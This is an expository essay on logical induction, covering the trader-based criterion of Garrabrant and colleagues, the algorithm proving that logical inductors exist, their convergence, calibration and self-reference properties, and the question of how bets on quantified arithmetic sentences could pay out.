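Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share each day, and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares. Worlds in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false are still plausible, and in those worlds the trader's net worth is −$4.50. On day 10 the trader buys a tenth share, and those worlds are ruled out. Its ten shares cost $5 and are now worth $10, so it is ahead by $5, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without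 limit.

Buying at 50 cents every day would not count as exploitation if the sentence were independent of PA, because the trader's possible losses would grow as fast as its possible gains. After n days its net worth would be n/2 dollars in some plausible worlds and −n/2 dollars in others.

A trader can nevertheless profit from independent sentences. Suppose A is the statement that PA is consistent and B is a roundabout statement that it isn't, so that it takes a proof to see that one of them must be true. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Until the process publishes "A or B", both sentences are false in some plausible worlds, where the trader is down $5. After that, at least 10 of the shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so the trader is up at least $5. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase every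 day, it gains at least another $5 each time.

If PA is consistent, it proves neither A nor B, so no announcement ever settles either sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues say that one can roughly picture the reasoner paying $1 a share when a proof appears, but in this example it never has to pay. The trader gains only in the value of its shares, which is the same in every plausible world.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a *logical inductor* over that process. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor.

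Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies the definition to a problem in game theory in which two programs can read each other's code and each must choose whether to cooperate. One program may have to act before it has found a proof of what the other will do. In that case, it can use a logical inductor's price for the sentence "the other program cooperates" as its degree of confidence in that sentence.

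### What remains of the Dutch book argument

The classical Dutch book argument requires a reasoner to be safe from every bettor, including one who knows a digit of pi that the reasoner doesn't. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that this is implausibly strong. Mercier and colleagues showed that no computable probabilities over PA can meet it. The logical induction criterion weakens this requirement, as Hacking's proposal did.

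The criterion is more lenient in three respects. It applies only to bettors whose strategies a fast program can produce. Their winnings are measured in the worlds that are plausible on the day, which include worlds that a cleverer reasoner would have ruled out. And it allows any finite loss. A reasoner can lose a million dollars to a trader and still satisfy the criterion, provided that the trader's possible winnings never exceed some fixed limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days. So satisfying the criterion doesn't guarantee that the prices on day 1,000, or on any other particular day, are sensible.

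In another respect the criterion is stricter than the classical condition. A Dutch book is a guaranteed profit, but a trader can exploit a market without one, as long as its losses are limited and its possible winnings are not. Suppose a deductive process publishes one digit of pi a day, and a reasoner who has computed the digits in advance prices every claim about them at exactly 1 or 0. On day n a trader looks at the claim that tomorrow's digit is a 7, and if the price is 0 it takes n shares for nothing. The next day the process publishes some other digit and the shares become worthless, so the trader has neither gained nor lost. But on day n it was still plausible that the digit would be a 7, and in those worlds the trader had n dollars. Its possible winnings therefore have no limit as n grows, and it exploits the market even though every price was correct.

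This verdict is strange for a reasoner who made no mistakes, but the rule behind it makes more sense for one who is guessing. A reasoner who sells shares for nothing accepts unlimited losses if the sentence turns out to be true, and should hesitate to do that without a proof. A logical inductor can still become almost certain of tomorrow's digit, as long as its prices approach 1 and 0 gradually enough that traders can't collect ever larger numbers of nearly free shares.

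### Why traders have to be fast

The traders' computing time must be limited, because a trader with enough time could run the reasoner's own program. Let Xₙ be a sentence that says "the price of Xₙ on day n is below 50 cents". The technique behind Gödel's theorem produces such sentences. A slow trader calculates the reasoner's price for Xₙ in advance. If the price will be below 50 cents, Xₙ is true, so the trader buys a share and gains more than 50 cents. Otherwise Xₙ is false, so the trader sells a share and gains at least 50 cents. If the trader waits for the deductive process to settle each sentence before trading again, it never risks more than $1. Every computable market over PA can therefore be exploited by some computable trader that takes longer than the reasoner.

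Traders must have less time than the reasoner, but the limit need not be polynomial. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is convenient. For instance, running one polynomial-time program after another still takes polynomial time. They say a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

Traders limited to polynomial time can still use a great variety of strategies. In the discussion under Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-developed the theory, considers the creative leaps that lead mathematicians to good guesses. If some mental procedure produces those leaps, then presumably a polynomial-time program can carry it out, and a trader can use it. The reasoner's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. The argument depends on the assumption that such a program exists, and it doesn't show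 how many days the prices would need to become that accurate.

The choice of traders also affects the prices. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* starts with any logical inductor over PA and the sentences Xₙ about its prices. By a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, that inductor's own prices for these sentences approach 1/2. The post then constructs a second market that also withstands traders with more computing time, enough to run the first inductor and work out whether each Xₙ is true. This market still withstands the original traders, so it is a logical inductor too, but its prices approach 1 for the true Xₙ and 0 for the false ones. The criterion therefore doesn't determine a single set of prices, even for a fixed stream of proofs.

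Sam Eisenstat had asked whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor, and this pair shows that it isn't. The average price of Xₙ is close to 75 cents if Xₙ is true and close to 25 cents if it is false. A fast trader can't work out whether Xₙ is true directly, but it can infer this from the price, so it buys whenever the price is near 75 cents and sells whenever the price is near 25 cents.

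### Combining all the traders into one

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that computes one. Because there are infinitely many traders, the algorithm first combines them into a single trader. It then simulates that trader and sets prices that leave it nothing to gain.

The algorithm begins by listing the efficiently computable traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and enforces the time limit itself. For a program M and a polynomial f, it runs M on the number n for f(n) steps. If M produces a valid strategy for day n in that time, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The kth trader starts trading on day k, so the algorithm has only finitely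 many traders to simulate on any one day. Starting late can reduce a trader's winnings by only a finite amount, so it doesn't affect whether they are unbounded.

Many of these traders are reckless, and their losses could cancel out a good trader's winnings. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader's budget is $5, its net worth in some plausible world is −$3, and today's order could lose another $8 in that world. The trader can lose only $2 more there, so the algorithm cuts the whole order to a quarter of its size. If plausible worlds require different cuts, the algorithm makes the largest one. If the trader's net worth fell to −$5 or lower in any plausible world on an earlier day, the algorithm permanently stops it from trading.

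A budget has no effect on a trader whose losses never reach it. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so some budget is large enough never to restrict it. The size needed isn't known in advance, so the algorithm enters each trader many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.

The combined trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the *trading firm*, adds up all these orders with shrinking weights. The kth trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. It can lose at most b dollars, so it costs the firm at most b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and these amounts add up to $2 over all traders and budgets. (The infinite list of budgets isn't an obstacle. Beyond a certain size, a budget exceeds everything that the trader could have lost so far, so all larger budgets produce the same order and the algorithm can add their weights together.)

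The firm exploits a market whenever any trader on the list does. Suppose the third trader exploits it with a budget of $5. Its weight is 1/2⁸, or 1/256. When it is ahead by a million dollars in some plausible world, it contributes about $3,906 to the firm, and everyone else's losses can reduce that by at most $2. The firm's possible winnings therefore grow without limit if the trader's do. This means the reasoner only has to defeat the firm to defeat every efficiently computable trader.

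### Finding prices that leave no profit

Suppose the firm trades in just one sentence, and its strategy for today is to buy 3 − 5p shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling. It would buy 3 shares at $0, sell 2 at $1, and not trade at $0.60. The reasoner announces a price of $0.60, so the firm makes no profit whether the sentence is true or false.

Some strategies have no such point because they buy at every price. The reasoner can then set the price at $1, and the firm can't gain by buying because a share is never worth more than that. If the strategy sells at every price, the reasoner sets the price at $0.

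When there are several sentences, the firm's order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Suppose A and B are priced at p and q dollars, and the firm buys q − p shares of A and 1 − p − q shares of B. Adjusting p to stop the trade in A can restart the trade in B, so the reasoner has to find both prices together. Both trades stop when each price is 50 cents.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist however many sentences are involved. It says that if a continuous rule moves the points of a cube (of any finite dimension) to points of the same cube, then it leaves at least one point where it was. Here a point is a list of prices, one for each sentence that the firm might trade today, and the rule is:

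new price = old price + number of shares the firm orders at the old prices

The rule adds the number of shares the firm buys of a sentence to that sentence's price, counting sales as negative, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. (Adding a number of shares to a price has no economic meaning, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but it does what the proof needs.) If the rule leaves a list of prices unchanged, the firm buys only sentences priced at $1, since the rule would raise any lower price, and sells only sentences priced at $0, since the rule would lower any higher price. It therefore makes no profit in any world.

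The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers. For example, if the firm's order is 1 − 2p² shares, trade stops at a price of 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The algorithm therefore goes through all possible lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm's order for day n gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world. The search always ends, because the firm's profit varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so it is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars at fractions close enough to that point. Each check takes finitely many steps, because the order involves only finitely many sentences and there are only finitely many ways to make them true or false.

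Over all days, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1 in any world. Because its possible winnings have an upper limit, it doesn't exploit the market. If any efficiently computable trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no such trader does, and the prices form a logical inductor.

The price-setting step limits the firm's profit in all worlds, including inconsistent ones, without using the published proofs. Proofs enter the calculation through the budgets, which depend on the worlds that are still plausible, and through any proof searches that the traders' programs run. A trader that keeps betting against a theorem runs out of money after the process publishes the theorem, and its orders then stop influencing the prices.

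### Gradual responses to prices

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous rules, so a trader's orders must change continuously with prices. Garrabrant and colleagues ensure this by letting traders compute their orders only from prices and fractions, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers that are at least 1. A trader can't follow the instruction "buy one share below 50 cents and otherwise sell one", but it can buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one at any price from 51 cents, and shift smoothly from buying to selling in between. The transition can take place over any range of prices wider than zero, however narrow.

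Without this restriction, a trader could exploit the sentence Xₙ, which is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. By buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above, the trader would gain at least 50 cents whatever price the reasoner chose. If the trader instead shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which it does neither, and the reasoner can choose that price.

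Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices, since a small enough change in price barely changes their trades. They also argue that a market needs some restriction of this kind to have accurate prices for sentences about itself. The slow trader in the earlier argument gets around the restriction by calculating the price in advance instead of observing it, so its order for the day can be a fixed number.

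### The cost of running the algorithm

The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. Suppose the firm's order on some day involves 50 unrelated units. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, ways to assign them true or false, and the algorithm has to consider all of them for every list of prices it tries. Even if it tried only prices in whole cents, there would be about 10¹⁰⁰ lists, and the required accuracy doubles every day.

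Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They can't give a definite running time because it depends on the orders in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions, which the definition doesn't specify. They expect that inductors that spend more time on each day's prices will need fewer days to reach good ones, but they leave the details of this trade-off as an open problem.

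For every logical inductor over a theory like PA, the price of each theorem converges to 1, but no program can calculate in advance how long this will take. Suppose a program could, so that for any sentence A and any margin it named a day after which the price of A would stay within that margin of 1 if A were a theorem. We could then decide whether A is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of A. The other looks for a margin, and a day after the one named for it, on which the price of A is below 1 by more than that margin. If A isn't a theorem, its price converges to a limit below 1, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always succeed, so we would have a program that decides which sentences are theorems of PA, and no such program exists.

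The algorithm also can't focus on a particular question, for example by spending its time only on sentences that bear on Goldbach's conjecture. Corfield regrets this in the discussion under Yuan's post, because the basis for a mathematician's reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture seems to him one of the most interesting parts of the subject. Garrabrant and colleagues accept the limitation and suggest that another program might select the questions and consult an inductor along the way.

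Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence and favours the simpler ones. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea, consulting many predictors and giving more weight to those that do well, is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that their method will lead to useful approximations in the same way, and that it will help researchers who design AI systems to reason about programs. They emphasise that each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the whole sequence, while a trader can specialise. For example, the trader that compares A with "not not A" only removes one kind of inconsistency from the prices.

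### One stream of proofs or all of them

The criterion applies to a market and one particular deductive process, so a programmer who knows which process the reasoner will face can cheat by adding a trader that runs the process ahead of schedule and bets on what it will publish. The proof that the market is a logical inductor still holds. The trader's bets will push prices towards the right answers, but only because the programmer supplied them.

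Participants in later forum discussion have argued that the interesting property is a stronger one than the definition requires. A single procedure should turn the proofs published so far into prices that satisfy the criterion, whatever process the proofs come from. Stored answers for one process don't help with the others. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has this property. It sets the prices for day n using only what the process has published up to day n, and the proof that it works doesn't depend on what that material contains. It would work just as well if the process published theorems of set theory or descriptions of images from a webcam.

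The stronger requirement also makes it less troubling that the criterion rejects the reasoner who knew the digits of pi. One participant recalled an unpublished result about a slightly weaker criterion, which allows prices to be correct from the start and never change. For a single deductive process, the weaker criterion accepts markets that the original one rejects. But any procedure that satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one. If the result is right, the only additional markets the original criterion rejects are those made to fit a particular process.

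## What a logical inductor comes to believe

The definition of a logical inductor involves only traders and prices, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive about fifty theorems from it. In most of the proofs, they suppose that the prices have some flaw and describe a trader that profits from it. Since no fast trader can exploit a logical inductor, its prices can't have the flaw.

### Where prices settle

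The first theorem is that, for each sentence A, the prices P₁(A), P₂(A), P₃(A), ... converge to a limit, written P∞(A).

Suppose instead that the price of A kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share in each dip and sell it after each rise, making at least 20 cents a round without knowing whether A is true or even what it means. But if it bought a share every day the price was low, it might pick up 10 shares in one dip, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, and its possible losses would have no limit. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share.

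The limits are also coherent. Suppose PA proves that A and B are not both true, but their prices settle at 30 cents each and the price of "A or B" settles at 50 cents. A trader waits until the published theorems rule out worlds where both are true and the three prices are close to their limits. From then on, it sells a share of A and a share of B each day for about 60 cents in total and buys a share of "A or B" for about 50. The payoffs cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader gains about ten cents a day.

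Some starting day is late enough for this trader, and one of the possible trading programs has that day written into it, so the trader doesn't have to calculate when to start. The criterion covers every fast program, including those that nobody would know how to choose.

Because the limiting prices are coherent, P∞ is a probability distribution over the completions of PA. Like any coherent assignment, it can give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences independent of PA. P∞ is limit-computable, since a program can compute each day's prices. Mercier and colleagues showed that no coherent probability over PA is computable.

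### Sentences that the axioms leave open

If PA doesn't refute A, then P∞(A) is above 0, and if PA doesn't prove A, then P∞(A) is below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *non-dogmatism*. To see why it holds, suppose the price of some unrefuted sentence sank towards 0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than the dollar, but its number of shares would grow without limit. Since PA doesn't refute the sentence, it is always true in some plausible world, where each share is worth $1.

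A similar guarantee covers theories with infinitely many axioms. Suppose the language includes a symbol, ∈, that the inductor's axioms don't mention. Set theorists use ∈ for "is a member of", and the standard set theory, ZFC, has infinitely many axioms about it. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor's limiting probability for the first n axioms together stays above some fixed positive number for every n. A reasoner who treated each axiom as a separate coin toss would instead give the first ten a joint probability of 1/1,024, and the joint probability would fall to 0 as the list grew. The guarantee holds for any list of axioms that a program can produce, if the list is consistent with the inductor's own theory.

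The extra symbols could also stand for facts about the world, such as the results of a series of coin tosses. Solomonoff's prediction method gives some probability to each finite run of results. Garrabrant and colleagues show that P∞ gives every run at least a fixed fraction of that probability, so with enough time a logical inductor learns from observations about as well as Solomonoff's method does. The logical inductor does better on sequences that encode completions of PA, because P∞ gives them positive total probability and Solomonoff's method gives them none.

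### Conditioning on new axioms

The usual formula for the probability of a sentence A given another sentence B divides the price of "A and B" by the price of B. On a given day, the result can exceed 100%. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, which would make the conditional price of A 1,200%. They therefore cap the conditional price at 100%. They prove that replacing each day's prices with the prices conditional on B gives a logical inductor over the original theory with B added as an axiom.

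A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could also exploit the original ones, because it can build a conditional bet from ordinary shares. Suppose a share of B costs 50 cents and a share of "A and B" costs 30 cents, so the conditional price of A given B is 60 cents. The trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.6 shares of B, which costs nothing overall. If B is false, all these shares are worthless. If B is true, the trader has a share of A and owes 60 cents, as if it had bought A at the conditional price.

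The theorem also allows conditioning on one new axiom a day. If we start with a logical inductor over pure logic and condition on the first axiom of PA on day 1, the first two on day 2 and so on, we get a logical inductor over PA. This depends on the guarantee for infinite theories, because the probability of the growing list of axioms has to stay above some fixed positive number.

There is no such guarantee if B is refutable. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly explain what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. The 1994 proof showed that every statement follows from that assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues expect an inductor's conditional prices to be reasonable before B is refuted, but they have not proved this.

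Conditioning can also produce two logical inductors over PA that disagree forever. Let S be a sentence independent of PA, and let b be a new symbol that PA's axioms don't mention. Suppose an inductor's limiting probabilities for S and b are both 1/2, and it treats them as unrelated, so "b or S" has probability 3/4. If we condition on "b or S", the probability of S rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. If we condition on "b or not S" instead, it falls to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. Neither new axiom adds to what PA proves about sentences without b, because making b true satisfies either one. If we ignore the sentences that contain b, we have two logical inductors over PA, one settling on 2/3 for S and the other on 1/3.

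The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting probability of "b or S" below 1, so conditioning on it always raises the probability of S. The pair of inductors in *the set of logical inductors is not convex* also had different prices, but only for sentences that the deductive process eventually settles. Here no further proof can end the disagreement, and both inductors satisfy the criterion. The limiting price of an independent sentence therefore depends on the choice of inductor as well as on the axioms.

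### Belief ahead of proof

Reaching good beliefs in the limit is not very hard. A program could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appeared, and in the limit it would give probability 1 to all the theorems and only the theorems. In 2012, Abram Demski described a computable procedure whose limit is fully coherent. As Garrabrant and colleagues say, the main appeal of logical induction is that its probabilities become reasonable before the proofs arrive.

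The central example in "Logical Induction" is a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although PA can't prove that it always does. Let Aₙ be the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". PA proves each Aₙ, because the program's run on input n can be written out as a proof, but that run may take longer than the age of the universe. The sentence Aₙ itself is quick to write down. For any list of theorems, such as the Aₙ, whose nth member a program can write down in polynomial time, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

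Suppose the price of Aₙ on day n was below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the process to publish a proof, collect at least five cents of profit, and then look for the next such day. The trader would never hold more than one unproved share, so it would never risk more than a dollar, and its profits would grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

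The inductor also learns how sentences on different lists are related. PA proves that exactly one of three claims is true: that the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each claim may be hard to predict, but their prices on day n come to add up to about $1. If the total kept rising above $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each, pay out exactly $1 when the answer came, and keep at least five cents. The general theorem covers much more complicated relationships. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to about $3, even while nobody can tell which three.

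### Digits of pi and calibration

The theorem about lists of theorems doesn't help with sentences about the digits of pi, because some are true and others are false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define when a list of decidable sentences looks random to a reasoner with limited time. Roughly, a list is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p, both in the whole list and in every infinite part of it that a fast program could pick out, even using the market's prices. They prove that for such a list, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

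Let the nth sentence be "digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7", so that the hundredth sentence is about the googolth digit. If nobody can quickly pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare, the prices of these sentences must tend to ten cents. If the prices fell below eight cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days, holding no more than one unsettled share at a time to limit its risk. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, so the trader would gain at least two cents a share on average.

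A reasoner that keeps charging ninety cents for such tickets therefore violates the criterion, even if it hasn't overlooked any proof. The theorem assumes that these digits are hard to predict, which nobody has proved. It also applies only to the list as a whole, so a logical inductor could still charge ninety cents for the claim about the googolth digit on day 100.

Another set of theorems concerns *calibration*, which forecasters have when it rains on about 80% of the days for which they announce an 80% chance of rain. Take a list of decidable sentences that a program can write down quickly, and suppose that infinitely many of them cost between 70 and 80 cents on their own days. If the proportion of truths among these sentences converges, it converges to a number between 0.7 and 0.8. If it converged to 0.9, a trader could buy all of them and gain at least ten cents a share on average. (The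 precise theorem gives a sentence partial weight when its price is near the edge of the range, so that traders can respond gradually.)

A forecaster whose "80%" predictions come true too rarely can appear calibrated by also assigning 80% to a few statements that are certain to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove something stronger than calibration. If a fast program uses the prices to select some of the sentences, and the average difference between price and truth value on those sentences converges, it converges to zero.

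The condition that the average converges matters because some lists have no stable proportion of truths. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each block has its own remote digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Fifty cents is a sensible price for each sentence. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the next block is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. A reasoner with sensible prices will therefore look badly calibrated most of the time. Here the theorem guarantees only that the average gap comes close to zero again and again. Another theorem still gives a price of about fifty cents, provided mainly that the digits are hard to predict. Its test for randomness uses only sentences spaced far enough apart that the reasoner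 can learn whether one is true before pricing the next.

### How long the learning takes

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually, which can be very late. Suppose the deductive process publishes the nth theorem on some list on day 10ⁿ, and the inductor keeps pricing these theorems at 94 cents. The trader that waits for each proof buys the first theorem on day 1 and collects a dollar on day 10. It then buys the tenth theorem, which the process publishes on day ten billion. By then it has made twelve cents on two trades. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could profit faster, but they have no general bound on how long a logical inductor can take to learn a pattern.

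Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days never disqualifies it, so no finite record of a reasoner's prices, however unreasonable they are, can show that it isn't a logical inductor. The criterion alone therefore doesn't determine what to believe about Goldbach's conjecture this year. A specific algorithm does give specific prices, which may be good, but the theorems don't establish that they are.

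Mercier and colleagues make the same complaint about limit-computable probabilities in general. They write that with no known rate of convergence, "a miss here is as good as a mile".

They call for a "middle ground" between a probability that respects all of PA's theorems, which no program can compute, and a computable assignment that ignores how sentences follow from one another, which defeats the purpose of using a logical language. They don't discuss logical induction, but its daily prices seem to lie between these extremes. A program can compute the prices, and although they aren't coherent on any given day, they come to respect every logical relationship that a fast program can list.

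The prices fit less well with Mercier and colleagues' suggestion that a reasoner who has learned A, and that A implies B, should conclude B. A logical inductor's conditional price for B given both premises tends to 1, as long as the premises together keep a positive probability. But the price of B could still be ten cents on the day the deductive process publishes the premises. Gaifman's local coherence does better here because it constrains a reasoner's probabilities at every moment, but it applies only to a finite set of sentences that somebody has to choose. Logical induction covers every sentence, but without any guarantee about the prices on a particular day. I think it counts as a middle ground, but without rates of convergence it doesn't address the complaint that led Mercier and colleagues to look for one.

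### Sentences about the inductor's own prices

A logical inductor is a program, and PA can express claims about what programs output, so the inductor has to price sentences about its own prices. In simple cases it learns to do this accurately. Suppose Aₙ costs 80 cents on day n, while the sentence "Aₙ costs more than 70 cents on day n" costs only 60 cents. A trader with access to both prices can buy the second sentence and profit when the deductive process confirms it. The prices of such sentences therefore tend to $1 when they are true and $0 when they are false, except where the price of Aₙ is very close to the threshold.

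The exception matters for the sentence Xₙ, which is true if and only if its price on day n is below 50 cents. No price is right, because a share is worth $1 if that price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise.

The price of Xₙ on day n nevertheless tends to 50 cents. If it were below 45 cents infinitely often, a trader could gain more than 55 cents a share by buying on those days, and if it were above 55 cents infinitely often, a trader could gain as much by selling. When the price is close to 50 cents, traders can't react to the tiny difference that decides whether Xₙ is true, because their trades have to change gradually with the price. After day n, it is easy to check whether Xₙ is true, and its price eventually moves to $1 or $0.

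We can replace 50 cents in the sentence with any other amount. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price tends to 80 cents and has to fall just below it about 80% of the time, as far as any fast test can detect. If it fell below more often than that, traders could profit by buying. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking you how likely it is that your answer to this same question will be under 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. Becoming confident that it will be gives you reason to lower your answer, and becoming doubtful gives you reason to raise it, so your answer hovers around 80%.

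Similar theorems cover future prices. Today's price for a sentence comes to match today's expectation of its price on a later day, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying now and selling later, or the reverse. An inductor also comes to trust its later prices. Roughly, on the assumption that a sentence's later price will be above 95 cents, its price today is at least about 95 cents. The theorem blurs the threshold because a sharp one would fail for paradoxical sentences like Xₙ. On the assumption that the later price of such a sentence will be 50 cents or more, the inductor rightly gives it a probability near 0.

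### A probability that describes itself

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had taken a different approach to self-reference in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic can't define its own truths. They asked whether a language could contain a symbol for its own probabilities instead. They added a symbol P to the language, so that sentences can mention the probabilities of sentences, and looked for a coherent assignment that obeys a *reflection principle*. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

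if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

An assignment that obeys this principle is certain of its own values to any degree of accuracy, but not necessarily exactly. This matters for a sentence L that is true if and only if P(L) < 1/2. If P(L) were below 1/2, the principle would make the assignment certain of that, and therefore of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 1/2, the assignment would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. P(L) must therefore be exactly 1/2.

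The assignment then gives probability 1 to the claim that P(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any closer pair of fractions on either side of 1/2. But it gives only probability 1/2 to the claim that P(L) is below 1/2, because that claim is equivalent to L. This is coherent because in some completions P(L) can differ from 1/2 by less than any ordinary fraction. If the principle used ≤ in place of <, the assignment would have to give probability 1 to the claim that P(L) is at least 1/2, and therefore probability 0 to L, which is a contradiction.

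Christiano and colleagues prove that a coherent assignment obeying the reflection principle exists, but they don't show how to find one. For any coherent assignment Q, they consider the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < Q(A) < b", written with the symbol P in place of Q. This set always has at least one member, and the average of any two members is also a member. A generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, originally due to Shizuo Kakutani, then implies that some Q belongs to its own set, and this Q obeys the reflection principle.

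The fixed point in the logical induction algorithm involves only finitely many sentences each day, so a program can find a good enough approximation to it. Christiano and colleagues need a fixed point for infinitely many sentences at once, and their proof does not include a similar procedure for finding one.

A logical inductor's limiting probabilities, P∞, can't obey the reflection principle about themselves. They are limit-computable, so they can be defined in arithmetic, and PA can express claims such as "P∞(A) is between 0.31 and 0.32". The reflection principle would require P∞ to give probability 1 to every true claim of this form. By non-dogmatism, P∞ gives probability 1 only to theorems, so PA would have to prove all these claims. A program could then compute P∞(A) to any accuracy by searching PA's proofs for a narrow enough range. (PA couldn't also prove a range well away from the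 true value, because it would then contradict itself.) But P∞ is coherent, and no program can compute a coherent probability over PA. An assignment that obeys the reflection principle therefore has to give probability 1 to some sentences that its axioms don't prove.

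## What a bet on "for all numbers" could pay

A ticket on a digit of pi pays as soon as someone computes the digit. It is less clear when a ticket on Goldbach's conjecture should pay. If some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, a long enough search will find it and the ticket will be worthless. But if the conjecture is true, checking even numbers one by one will never confirm it, and the holder can collect only if someone finds a proof.

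*Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* notes that the usual Dutch book argument assumes every bet is eventually decided, while mathematicians who bet on an open conjecture might never collect. Weatherson, in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, considers bets that pay only when the outcome becomes known. A ticket on a sentence and a ticket on its negation may then both go unpaid forever, so a person could reasonably offer less than a dollar for the pair. Weatherson argues that such bets support probabilities based on intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" as a general law.

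A logical inductor keeps the ordinary rule because it also assigns value to shares that no proof has settled. One share of A and one of "not A" are together worth $1 in every plausible world. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) look for a different solution, one whose payoff depends on facts about particular numbers rather than on what a theory proves.

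### What checking numbers can settle

How far we can get by checking one number after another depends on a sentence's quantifiers.

| Form of the sentence | Example | What checking can do |
|---|---|---|
| A finite calculation | The googolth digit of pi is a 7 | Confirm or refute it |
| Some number has F | Pi contains a hundred 7s in a row | Confirm it if it is true |
| Every number has F | Goldbach's conjecture | Refute it if it is false |
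| For every x there is a y | Above every number there are two primes that differ by 2 | Neither |
| For every x there is a y such that, for every z | In the long run, a tenth of pi's digits are 7s | Neither |

(In the second and third rows, F is a property that a finite calculation can check. The last example says that, for every margin, there is a place in pi after which the proportion of 7s so far always stays within that margin of a tenth.)

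Bets on sentences with a single quantifier are fairly easy to define. A ticket on "pi contains a hundred 7s in a row" can pay when somebody finds them. For sentences that checking can refute but not confirm, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the example "Bob is immortal". The ticket pays $1 at once, and the holder must return the dollar if Bob dies. A ticket on Goldbach's conjecture could work the same way, with the holder returning the dollar if somebody finds a counterexample.

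Neither arrangement works for the twin prime conjecture, in the fourth row. Finding a pair of twin primes above a million doesn't show that there are more above a billion, and a long stretch without any pairs could still be followed by more.

### The consistency of Peano arithmetic

The sentence that PA is consistent, Con(PA), belongs in the third row. It means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and a program can check any particular number. I assume from here on that PA is consistent. PA then neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so a logical inductor over PA settles on a price for it strictly between $0 and $1.

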